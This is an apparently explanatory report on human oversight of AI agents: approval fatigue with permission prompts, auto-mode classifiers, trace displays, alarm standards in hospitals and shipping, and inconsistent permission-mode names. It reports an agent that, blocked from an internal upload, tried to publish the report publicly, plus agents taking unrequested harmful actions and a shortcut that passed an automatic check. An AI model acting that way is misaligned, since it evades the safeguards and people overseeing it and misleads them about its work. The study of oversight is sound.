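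*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the classifier stopped it. An operator who refuses a request by hand has to watch for the agent trying to get the same result another way, possibly through a request that looks unrelated.

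### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39 percent of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of all requests. The comparison with plans doesn't prove carelessness either, because people can reject a safe plan if they wanted something else. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to include a request they should refuse.

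Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands and let through just six that a tester refused. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

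The drop fits approval fatigue, but even testers who had seen few prompts approved five out of six dangerous commands, and fatigue can't explain most of those approvals. These testers may not have understood the commands, or may never have expected to find anything wrong.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had nothing at stake. Programmers working on their own files might read more carefully, though they might also be in more of a hurry. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects who was still being tested by then. The figures are a good reason to doubt that routine approval protects anyone, but they don't give a reliable miss rate for ordinary work.

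The evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) used public records of programmers reviewing code written by agents. It compared the early and late approval rates of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such contributions, 11,429 reviews in all. It reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. The rise in approval alone does not show habituation, because approval would also rise if the agents improved during those months or if reviewers learned whose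 work they could trust.

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. This matters because many tools offer to stop asking about an action, and a developer might mistake repeated approval for willingness to allow the action permanently, when the user only wanted to get on with the job.

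Many users switch permission requests off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. Requiring the agent to ask each time could mean hundreds of prompts in a session.

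### What the person sees

In 31 of the reports, the user got a prompt but could not tell from it what would happen. Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in that script. The user would have to open the script to know what they were approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could at least make clear whether an action can be undone.

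A full record of what the agent did can be too long to be an easy remedy. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take an operator half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

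In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better record. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser. Its trace lists the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. In their first study, 12 people each gave the agent three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

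A second study, again with 12 people, compared three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

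For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
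| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign made people faster at finding errors, but it improved accuracy by only two judgements out of 48. The published averages work out to 13 of 24 wrong answers caught with either display, so the whole gain came from people rejecting fewer correct answers. With the redesign, people also felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted.

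The check marks may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. Participants could also search the web themselves, which may have made the two displays look more alike than they would in a busy office. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance. The study still gives reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

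A process that looks reasonable can also contain an error even when the final answer is right. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at about the group's average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

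The lab's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it didn't, he could see at a glance, without reading the agent's steps, that something had gone wrong before the labelling began. But the plot can't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up shifts every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

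These observations come from one lab, whose researchers were examining finished benchmark runs, not answering requests under time pressure. They still suggest what an approval request could usefully show. For Ines's stock agent, a graph comparing this week's order with the past year's orders would reveal an order ten times too large faster than a list of steps would. Someone who knows the business has to choose that graph, because the agent's developer may not know what a normal week looks like.

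### When more requests make oversight less safe

If each request makes the reviewer a little less careful, asking about harmless actions can cause her to miss a dangerous one later. Turan turned this idea into a model. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score, lets those below a threshold go ahead and sends the rest to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action is

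*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests. By the 45th she catches 60 percent of dangerous actions, and from the 65th on she catches only 20 percent.

A dangerous action can get through if the guard fails to escalate it or a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the escalation threshold reduces the guard's misses but gives the reviewer more to check. Turan ran the model on the 125 coding actions with every possible threshold and three capacities.

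| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the result follows from that assumption. If reviewers stayed equally careful all day, escalating everything would be safest. The model also leaves out breaks, so its reviewer never recovers.

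The figures of 64 and 72 percent are not targets for a real workplace, because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, and 83 of the 125, or two-thirds, should have gone to a person. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 1,000 actions a shift, two of them deviations, escalating 64 percent would mean 640 requests.

Measurements from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough check of this idea. Suppose the operator in that example refuses 17 percent of deviations during her first 50 requests of a shift and 5 percent after that. If she reviewed every action over ten shifts containing 20 deviations, she would stop about one. If she reviewed only the 22 or so actions per shift that the low-threshold monitor flags, she would stop about three, even though the monitor misses two of the 20. This supports Turan's conclusion that asking less can be safer, but about 17 of the 20 deviations would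 still get through. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, while Anthropic's testers performed poorly from the start.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents tire their operators and also gradually make them less able to oversee anything. The user of an agent has to do her own work and judge the agent's steps at the same time. As she hands over more of the work, she practises it less, and eventually lacks the skill to recognise a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because a better system leaves its operator less prepared for when it fails.

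Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not shown it happening. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, developers may end up rewarding agents for confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny. Those would make the next user's review even worse.

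The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but fatigue, unlike lost skill, passes after a rest. None of the approval studies tested whether people became worse at programming or at judging code. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and on users' accounts of their own experience. The claim that overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

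They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Some users do seem to adapt, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned which steps to check. But someone who no longer gets approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision.

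Mitchell and colleagues say that better displays and explanations help but doubt that they are enough to solve the problem. The trace study supports them, since its redesign did not help people catch more wrong answers. Passi and Singh reach a similar view from their fieldwork, arguing that a button to pause or approve is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Samir Passi is an author of both works, so they are not independent.

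A third possibility is to let software do most of the checking, as auto mode does, rather than rely on routine approval. This fits part of what Mitchell and colleagues recommend, since their remedies include automatic checks and firm limits on what an agent may do without asking. Their argument applies to the decisions still left to the person. A user of auto mode who gets a request after three blocked actions has to make sense of a session she wasn't following, much like the driver who looks up from her book. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

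Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include having operators record their own judgement before they see the agent's, reviewing related actions in batches, and rotating people between tasks. Batches would at least avoid what happened in the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, where participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every mark and found it ineffective and frustrating.

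The most directly useful proposal is to plant known errors and record whether the operator catches them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test of this kind. An employer who did the same would learn how often operators catch errors, which can't be determined from a 97 percent approval rate. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could also use the results to monitor staff and judge their performance.

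## What tests of common alert and interface standards show

An employer can test its operators by planting errors for them to catch, but a common standard is harder to test because that requires comparing people who work with it and people who work without it. Hospitals, shipping companies and chemical plants have adopted standards for alerts or displays, but the tests mostly measure narrower things than operators' errors, such as whether people recognise a sound or how many alarms they hear in an hour.

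### Hospital alarm melodies

IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment. From 2006 it sorted alarms into seven categories, including oxygen, ventilation and temperature, plus a general one, and gave each a short melody. Edworthy, Reid and colleagues describe the rules in *The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms*. A high-priority alarm plays three notes, pauses, plays two more and then repeats all five. A medium-priority alarm plays three notes more slowly. Each note needs at least four harmonics (higher tones that sound along with it), partly so that other sounds are less likely to mask it.

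The standard alarm melodies were meant to let a nurse who had learned the oxygen melody on one manufacturer's monitor recognise it on another's. Clinicians struggled to tell the melodies apart even after repeated practice, although those with musical training did better. The high-priority melodies all have the same rhythm, so only their pitch distinguishes them. For example, the oxygen melody goes down the scale (C, B, A, then G, F) and the temperature melody goes up it (C, D, E, then F, G). In 2008 the melodies' designer wrote that they needed replacing.

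In 1986, researchers designed another set of alert sounds for an earlier version of the standard. It was rejected after interested people phoned a special line, listened to the sounds and gave their opinions. Atyeo and Sanderson compared it with the adopted set in 2015 and found that it performed better.

Judy Edworthy, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, led the redesign. Her team made four new sets of sounds and tested them against the melodies on 194 students and members of the public. Each person learned one set and heard the meaning of each sound only once. People recognised all four new sets more easily than the melodies. They did best with *auditory icons*, everyday sounds that suggest what they stand for, such as drumming for the heart and a rattling pillbox for drugs.

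*Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified* (2018) describes a more realistic test. Twenty anaesthesia providers worked in a simulated intensive care unit after a brief introduction to either the melodies or the auditory icons. The melody group identified 43 percent of the alarms and took 15 seconds on average, while the icon group identified 88 percent and took 12 seconds. The icon group's share of correct answers was about twice as high. The abstract describes that group as 26 times more likely to identify an alarm correctly because it uses a ratio of odds.

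The other results in the table come from Edworthy (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Shows That Auditory Icon Clinical Alerts Work Better Than Tones*.

| Correct answers | Tones | Auditory icons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intensive care unit | 43% | 88% |
| One alarm at a time | 41% | 78% |
| Two alarms together | 20% | 59% |
| Alarms during an unfolding clinical case | 80% | 89% |

The result for two alarms may add little to the result for one. If a pair counted as correct only when the listener named both alarms, someone who recognises 41 percent of single tones would get about 17 percent of pairs right (0.41 × 0.41), even if the two sounds did not interfere. For auditory icons the figure would be 61 percent. The measured scores are close to these figures, so auditory icons probably do better in pairs mainly because each one is easier to recognise.

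In the unfolding case, the advantage shrank to nine percentage points. The patient's condition may have helped listeners work out what an alarm meant, as it would on a real ward, so the benefit in practice could be much smaller than in the simulated intensive care unit. Edworthy has taken part in most of the experiments on the sounds her team designed, and the results would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the experiments.

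All these experiments compared a poor standard with a better one. None included a ward where each manufacturer chose its own sounds, so they can't show whether either standard is better than having none. Even a mediocre standard could help, because if five manufacturers each used their own sounds for eight categories, a nurse would have to learn 40 sounds instead of eight. But common sounds help little if people can't recognise them, and one experiment found that people learned a random set of sounds, with no link to their meanings, more easily than the standard melodies.

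The updated standard has recommended the auditory icons since 2021, according to Edworthy (2023). In her 2025 paper, she wrote that equipment was moving away from beeps and tones only slowly. The effect on patients is still unknown, because the experiments measured recognition, and a nurse who doesn't recognise a sound can usually look at the screen.

### Alarms, warnings and cautions at sea

A single ship's bridge may have equipment from more than 30 brands, according to research cited in Mallam's *Regulations for the Design of Ship Bridges* (2019). In the 2000s each device typically had its own alarms, and officers had to find out which one was sounding. For *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management* (2009), Motz, Hockel and colleagues recorded every alarm on six ships and interviewed 13 of their officers. Most looked forward to no longer having to "run around the bridge" to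 find the source of an alarm, and 80 percent thought a central alarm display would help.

About half of the alarms warned of a possible collision or reported that the radar had lost track of another ship. Some were about ships in harbour on the far side of a strip of land. Officers rarely adjusted the alarm thresholds to suit the waters they were in. They often switched off the radar's alarm sound near port, where they were busiest.

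The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used these findings when it developed *Bridge Alert Management*. This standard uses "alert" as the general term and divides alerts into three kinds by how urgently the crew must respond.

| | When it applies | Sound | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The crew must act at once to avoid danger | Until someone acknowledges it | Flashes until someone acknowledges it |
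| Warning | There is no immediate danger, but there could be | Brief | Flashes until someone acknowledges it |
| Caution | The crew should know about it | None | Steady |

An alert's priority depends on the state of the whole ship as well as the faulty part. If one of three position sensors fails, the crew may get only a caution, because the other two still give a reliable position. A central display lists the alerts. Officers can use it to silence all alarms temporarily and to acknowledge alerts, except those they have to judge from an image, such as a radar picture.

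These rules address several problems in the hypothetical office described earlier, where Ines had three amber lights with three different meanings, but they don't limit the number of alerts. Lloyd's Register's *Alarm Management Report* (2024) notes that IEC 62923-1, the technical standard for Bridge Alert Management, doesn't specify how many alerts an officer can handle or give an objective test for identifying useless ones.

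### Two sister ships

Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and certifies ships, counted the alarms on two cruise ships of the same design. Both were less than three years old and met the Bridge Alert Management standard. Observers on each bridge recorded the alarms by hand during an overnight voyage of about 160 nautical miles. They counted 352 alarms on the first ship and 105 on the second, each in just under 16 hours.

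The table compares the average number of alarms per hour on these ships with earlier counts. The three older passenger ships were probably among the six that Motz and colleagues studied.

| | Open sea | Coastal waters | Harbours and other confined waters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ships of several types, 2000s | 4.4 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| Three passenger ships, about 20 years ago | 3.2 | 10.8 | 26.2 |
| Two sister ships that meet the standard | 9.5 | 18.3 | 27.9 |

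Lloyd's Register's *Alarms on ships must be rationalised to support crew welfare* presents the difference between the last two rows as increases of 197, 70 and 6 percent. These figures depend partly on which older ships are used. Using all six would give an increase of 72 percent in confined waters, although passenger ships are the fairer comparison.

These counts can't show whether the standard reduced or increased alarms, because newer ships also have more equipment that can raise them. A 2008 paper found that an electronic chart display alone had 44 possible alarms and a device that identifies nearby ships had 24. With both connected to the radar's tracking system, there were 108, and a complete integrated navigation system had 173. The IMO required only 48 on the whole bridge.

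The sister ships also differed threefold, which is more than the averages for the two periods did. Both ships met the same standard, so something the standard does not control must have caused the difference. The first ship used the chart and radar settings its company prescribed, while the second ship's captain had chosen more relaxed ones. The first ship also left port through a long, narrow entrance and met slightly more traffic. One voyage per ship is not enough to separate these causes.

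On another night, the observers counted 163 alarms in under three hours as the first ship passed through the Strait of Gibraltar. The two officers on watch estimated 50 to 70. They navigated mostly by looking out of the window while a lookout silenced the alarms. This was probably sensible, but a serious alarm could easily have gone unnoticed.

The three kinds of alert did not seem to help much either. Lloyd's Register interviewed 30 bridge officers, and none distinguished alarms from warnings, even after the interviewers explained the terms. Many of the first ship's alerts were warnings that it was approaching a turning point or entering a marked area. An experienced chief mate thought the marked-area warnings had no value and said everyone on board had become numb to them. In a 2021 study of electronic charts on 31 ships, British and Danish accident investigators also found that most users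 did not explicitly distinguish the kinds of alert. Neither study tested whether officers who don't know the terms might still respond differently to a brief sound and a continuous one.

Rules with different purposes can also combine badly. The captain of one of the world's largest cruise ships wrote to Lloyd's Register about a requirement to draw a safe corridor on the chart all the way to the pier. In a narrow channel, the ship's predicted path kept touching the edge of the corridor, which set off an alarm every 10 to 15 seconds during arrivals. The alarm sounded from 12 displays, slightly out of step, and the helmsman could not always hear his orders over it. It was louder than 85 decibels, although the captain read the rules as allowing no more than 70.

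### The button that disappeared

When officers change ships, they often have to learn new displays. In 2007 two organisations that represent mariners proposed *S-mode* to the International Maritime Organization. Every navigation system would include a standard display that an officer could call up with a single action, and manufacturers could keep their own designs alongside it.

Manufacturers objected that distinctive designs helped them sell equipment in a small, crowded market. Their association argued in 2014 that crews who could always switch to the standard display would have little reason to learn any other. It also thought a fixed display would be hard to update. Enough countries supported S-mode to keep it on IMO's agenda, but they could not agree on what the display should contain. In 2017 the manufacturers' association suggested standardising a few features of every display instead.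 The working group accepted this and dropped the S-mode button from the plan.

The guidelines that IMO approved in 2019 contain general design principles and four standard features:

- icons and terms for common functions
- the grouping of related information and controls
- a list of functions that officers must be able to reach quickly
- default settings

The standard features are mandatory for radars, electronic charts and integrated navigation systems made since January 2024, and for other navigation displays on the bridge since July 2025. Older equipment will remain in use for years.

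The working group's members were volunteers who mostly communicated by email and had a fixed deadline. They dropped any proposal that did not get broad support at once, so their own studies of how officers use the equipment had little influence on the result. Manufacturers also found the general principles too vague and wanted requirements they could test. An inspector can easily check whether a radar has the right icon, but it is much harder to certify that officers will understand what the radar is doing. A standard written this way will tend to cover what is easy to check, whether or not that is what causes errors.

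Zalewski's *A Critical Analysis of IMO S-Mode Guidelines* mainly criticises the guidelines' details. The guidelines introduce 204 icons and abbreviations, which officers will need time to learn. They also use "look-ahead" in two senses. On the electronic chart, it means how far into the future the system checks for danger (six minutes by default), while on the radar it means moving the ship's position off-centre to show more of the sea ahead.

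The chart's default also does not specify how wide an area the system checks. Suppose two ships travel at 10 knots and so cover one nautical mile in six minutes. The first ship's chart checks a wedge 30 degrees wide, which reaches about 0.27 miles to either side at its far end. The second ship's chart checks a strip that extends 0.1 miles to either side. A rock almost a mile ahead and 0.2 miles off the course line would set off an alert only on the first ship, although both use the standard six minutes. An officer who moved from the first ship to the second might take the lack of an alert to mean that there was no rock.

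Zalewski also worries that the new defaults could make some displays less alike. Under them, the chart shows movement relative to the seabed, and the radar shows it relative to the water. Each choice has a good reason, but in a current the same ship can appear to move in different directions on the two displays. Many existing systems use the seabed for both. Zalewski thinks simulator tests should settle whether the guidelines would make navigation safer before ships use the new equipment.

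### One style for many brands

OpenBridge, a research project led by two Norwegian universities and the research institute SINTEF, has the more ambitious aim of making equipment from different manufacturers look and work alike when a shipyard combines it on one bridge. More than 25 companies and other partners had joined by 2019.

*Open user interface architecture for digital multivendor ship bridge systems* (Nordby, Mallam and Lützhöft, 2019) proposes dividing the work between the companies that make each system and the company that combines them on a ship's bridge. It borrows methods from web development, where many pages can share one set of buttons, colours and layouts. For example, the company that combines the systems could decide that a lit switch always means "on", and every manufacturer's switches on that bridge could follow the rule. Manufacturers could still compete on what their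 radar detects or how well their autopilot steers.

Existing rules would not achieve this. Mallam and his colleagues collected more than 75 documents on ship bridge design and found much more detailed guidance on physical matters, such as console height, than on digital displays.

Nordby and colleagues expect greater consistency to reduce errors and the need for training, based on general research into how people use computers. Their paper describes a design and does not measure errors on a ship. The study of pilots who flew two similar aircraft found fairly few problems, so the benefit for trained officers could be modest if their systems are already much alike. Systems on a bridge with 30 brands probably aren't. An experiment could test the benefit by giving officers the same emergency on a bridge with mixed interfaces and on one with consistent interfaces.

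### A limit on the number of alarms

Chemical plants and power stations use standards for how much work alarms should create for an operator. The best known are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and the international standard IEC 62682. IEC 62682 recommends no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes, which gives the operator about a minute for each. At the Milford Haven refinery, two operators got about 25 a minute. The standard also recommends that the ten most frequent alarms account for no more than 5 percent of the total, because a few faulty alarms can easily cause operators to miss the rest.

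A limit like this has to apply to the total number of alarms that reach the operator. If each of 30 products on a bridge raised one alarm every ten minutes, every manufacturer could call its product quiet, but the officer would hear an alarm every 20 seconds on average. Somebody has to be responsible for the total, and on a ship only the owner or the company that integrates the bridge equipment can be.

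*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) applied these benchmarks to machinery logs from 11 ships. It is part of the same research as the bridge counts, and Schliemann-Haug works for Lloyd's Register.

| | Recommended | Range across the 11 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | 21 to 4,691 |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent | 5% or less | 12% to 90% |

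Only two ships, both ferries, met the recommendation for average alarm rates, and none met the other recommendation. The benchmarks were meant for control rooms that are always staffed, whereas many ships leave their engine rooms unattended at night. Frequent alarms are in one way worse on those ships, because each alarm may wake an engineer. On three of the five ships designed for unattended running, fewer than one night in five passed without an alarm.

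Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) describes the data as more than 40 million alarm events, but most of these can't have been separate alarms. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports that the data cover over 2,000 days and mentions a cruise ship that averaged 105 alarms an hour. Even at that rate, 2,000 days would produce only about five million alarms. The rest were presumably other log entries, such as records of someone acknowledging an alarm or a reading returning to normal.

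The benchmark for frequent alarms helps a crew decide which alarms to work on first. On one cruise ship, a researcher and the engineers spent seven days on the ten most frequent alarms and fixed the causes of six. Those six had produced 101,925 alarms in the previous six months, or 21 percent of the total. The owner later dealt with the other four. Some repairs were simple, such as topping up a tank. In another case, someone had fitted two valves the wrong way round, so the automatic controls worked in reverse, and changing the alarm threshold would have silenced the alarm without correcting the fault.

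The 21 percent is an estimate of the share of past alarms the repairs would have prevented, not a count of alarms after the repairs. New faults may have replaced the old ones, since the ship's list of frequent alarms had already changed between 2023 and the six months before the trial. Still, the valves' false alarms should stop once the valves work properly.

A comparison of two pairs of similar production units at a manufacturing site comes closer to testing alarms with and without a standard. In the newer units, engineers had *rationalised* the alarms, meaning they had checked each proposed alarm against set criteria before including it. The older units had little or no such checking. Over three months, the older units had up to seven times as many alarms and two to three times as many bursts of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, even though the newer units had about 40 percent more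 monitoring and control points and an emergency shutdown in the first month.

The difference is large enough that rationalisation looks worthwhile, but the newer units may also have had better equipment, and all the units were on one site. The comparison used alarm counts and did not include whether operators made fewer mistakes.

A low alarm count can also hide a problem. On some of the ships, if an engineer silenced an alarm without acknowledging it, it did not sound again when the same fault returned. During one cruise ship's departure, observers noticed 42 alarms while the system logged 106. Some of the missing alarms had coincided with others, and some had stayed silent because they had earlier been silenced without being acknowledged. A ship could therefore get closer to the benchmark of ten alarms in ten minutes by suppressing alarms its crew needs, so anyone who uses the benchmark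 should also check what happened to any missing alarms.

### Infusion pumps and standard drug strengths

Hospitals could provide the missing comparison between mixed and uniform equipment. Many use infusion pumps from several manufacturers, and a hospital that replaced them all with one model could count errors before and after the switch. Such evidence is hard to find, and most of it concerns drugs and hospital procedures.

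*Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* examined 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts. Observers compared each one with the doctor's order and the hospital's own policy. They found errors in 231 infusions (11.5 percent) and judged 23 of these potentially harmful. Error rates and local policies varied widely between trusts. A nurse who moves between trusts may therefore have to learn new rules even if the pumps are the same. But this variation alone doesn't show that a common policy would reduce errors, because the trusts also differed in many other ways.

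*The Effect of Standard Concentration Infusions on Medication Errors*, a 2025 review, looked at hospitals that gave drugs to babies and children in a few fixed strengths. Where strengths are not fixed, staff may prepare a different one for each child, and a misplaced decimal point can result in ten times the intended dose. In a 2005 study by Larsen and colleagues, errors fell from 3.1 to 0.8 per 1,000 doses after a hospital introduced standard strengths, and tenfold errors fell from 0.41 to 0.08 per 1,000.

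The same hospital also introduced better labels and pumps that check doses against a list of drugs. Any of these changes could have prevented many of the errors, particularly the tenfold ones. The review included only five studies and rated four at critical risk of bias, largely because hospitals had changed several things at once. Standard strengths also remove a calculation, whereas a standard pump display would only make the same task look familiar. The fall in errors is therefore encouraging for standard drug strengths but weak evidence for standard displays.

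A hospital could get better evidence by replacing its pumps one ward at a time, in random order. If errors fell in each ward soon after its change, but not in wards still waiting, the new pumps would be the most likely cause. But errors might have fallen because the new model was better than the old ones, not because the pumps were standardised. To distinguish these explanations, some wards would need to standardise on a model the hospital already had.

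### What a standard can cost

A common standard can keep a bad design in use for years. The hospital melodies remained the standard until 2021, 13 years after their designer had called for their replacement. Without a standard, a manufacturer could have changed its sounds in 2008, but nurses would then have had another set to learn. A mistake in a standard does the most harm when everyone adopts it, which is a good reason to test the standard on the people who will use it before making it mandatory. An afternoon of testing with a few dozen nurses would probably have been enough to find the problem with the melodies.

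Agreement also takes time. Seventeen years passed between the proposal for S-mode and the first mandatory features, and displays changed a great deal in the meantime. The manufacturers' concern about innovation was partly self-interested, but it had some basis, and Braune had raised a similar concern about aircraft in 1989. A standard for a few basic features leaves more room for improvement than one for a whole display, but it also leaves more differences for operators to learn.

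Two industries can each agree on a standard and still confuse people who work across both. In the IMO code, "alert" covers everything from an emergency to a minor notice. In EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682, an alert is something the operator can assess when there is time. An industry recommendation for cargo alarms on gas tankers draws on both the IMO code and these two standards. An engineer from a gas terminal who hears of an alert on the ship could reasonably assume that it can wait, even if it is an emergency.

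If a standard covers how systems detect danger, those systems may all miss the same danger. Suppose a ship has two independent ways to detect shallow water, and each misses one dangerous spot in ten. Together they miss only one in a hundred. If a standard required both to use the same chart, an error in the chart would make both miss the same spot, and together they could miss as many as one in ten. The crew might also be more confident than before, because the two systems would always agree.

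That is a reason to standardise how a warning looks and sounds while leaving manufacturers free to choose how they detect the problem. But warnings that look and sound the same can then have very different error rates, as the red triangles from the low-threshold and high-threshold monitors did. A standard could also require manufacturers to show how often their warnings are right under stated conditions, although this would take much more testing than checking the colour of a light.

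## Common conventions for AI agents from different developers

Most AI agents that write code or work on a person's computer have permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. Developers offer similar modes, from asking about nearly everything to asking about nothing. But they haven't agreed on names for them, and the same word can refer to a cautious mode in one product and a permissive one in another.

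### Four products and the word "auto"

The table sorts the modes of four products by what the agent may do without asking for permission. Claude Code comes from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI. goose is an open-source agent, and Open WebUI is a chat program that can also run other developers' agents. An asterisk marks a word that means something else in another cell.

| What the agent may do without asking a person | Claude Code | Codex | Open WebUI | goose |
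|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | Ask* | |
| Read files | Manual | Read-only | Auto* | Approve |
| Also edit files in the project | Accept edits | Ask for approval* or Auto* | | |
| Also do what a second model allows | Auto* | Auto-review | | |
| Almost anything | Bypass permissions | Full access | Full | Auto* |

"Auto" appears in four of the five rows. In Open WebUI, an agent in auto mode can read files and search the web but must ask before changing a file or running a command. In goose, Auto Mode lets the agent edit, create and delete files freely. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks most actions, is in between.

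OpenAI has used different names for the same combination of settings. With these settings, Codex edits files and runs commands in its working folder but asks before it uses the network or edits files elsewhere. In June 2026, *Agent approvals & security* called this combination "Auto". In September, *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide to permissions, called it "Ask for approval", while the app's settings screen called it "Default permissions". A programmer who switches from Claude Code's Manual mode to "Ask for approval" might expect Codex to ask before every edit, but it would edit files in the working folder without asking.

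The word "default" causes a different problem in Claude Code, whose settings files use it as the name for Manual mode. The name made sense when sessions started in Manual mode, but according to Anthropic, interactive sessions now normally start in auto mode. A manager who writes "default" in the settings file therefore gets Manual mode rather than the auto mode that normally applies when no mode is set.

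In Claude Code's "don't ask" mode, the agent refuses every action it would otherwise have asked about. This may be the product's most misleading label, because it sounds like permission to go ahead. "Bypass permissions" mode also stops nearly all the questions, but it does so by allowing the actions.

Developers sometimes improve the names of their agents' modes. Anthropic renamed two modes of its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, changing "Ask before acting" to "Manually approve" and "Act without asking" to "Skip all approvals". The second new name makes it clearer what the user gives up. The renaming also brought the extension's names closer to Claude Code's, which is much easier to do within one company than across several.

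Some products vary supervision by type of action. Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, had three tiers. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email ("watch mode"), and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has two. With "user confirmation", a person approves or refuses a proposed action. With "return of control", the person can also change the action's details or add information before it runs. A driver would take "return of control" to mean that they must start steering.

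### Keeping track of the active mode

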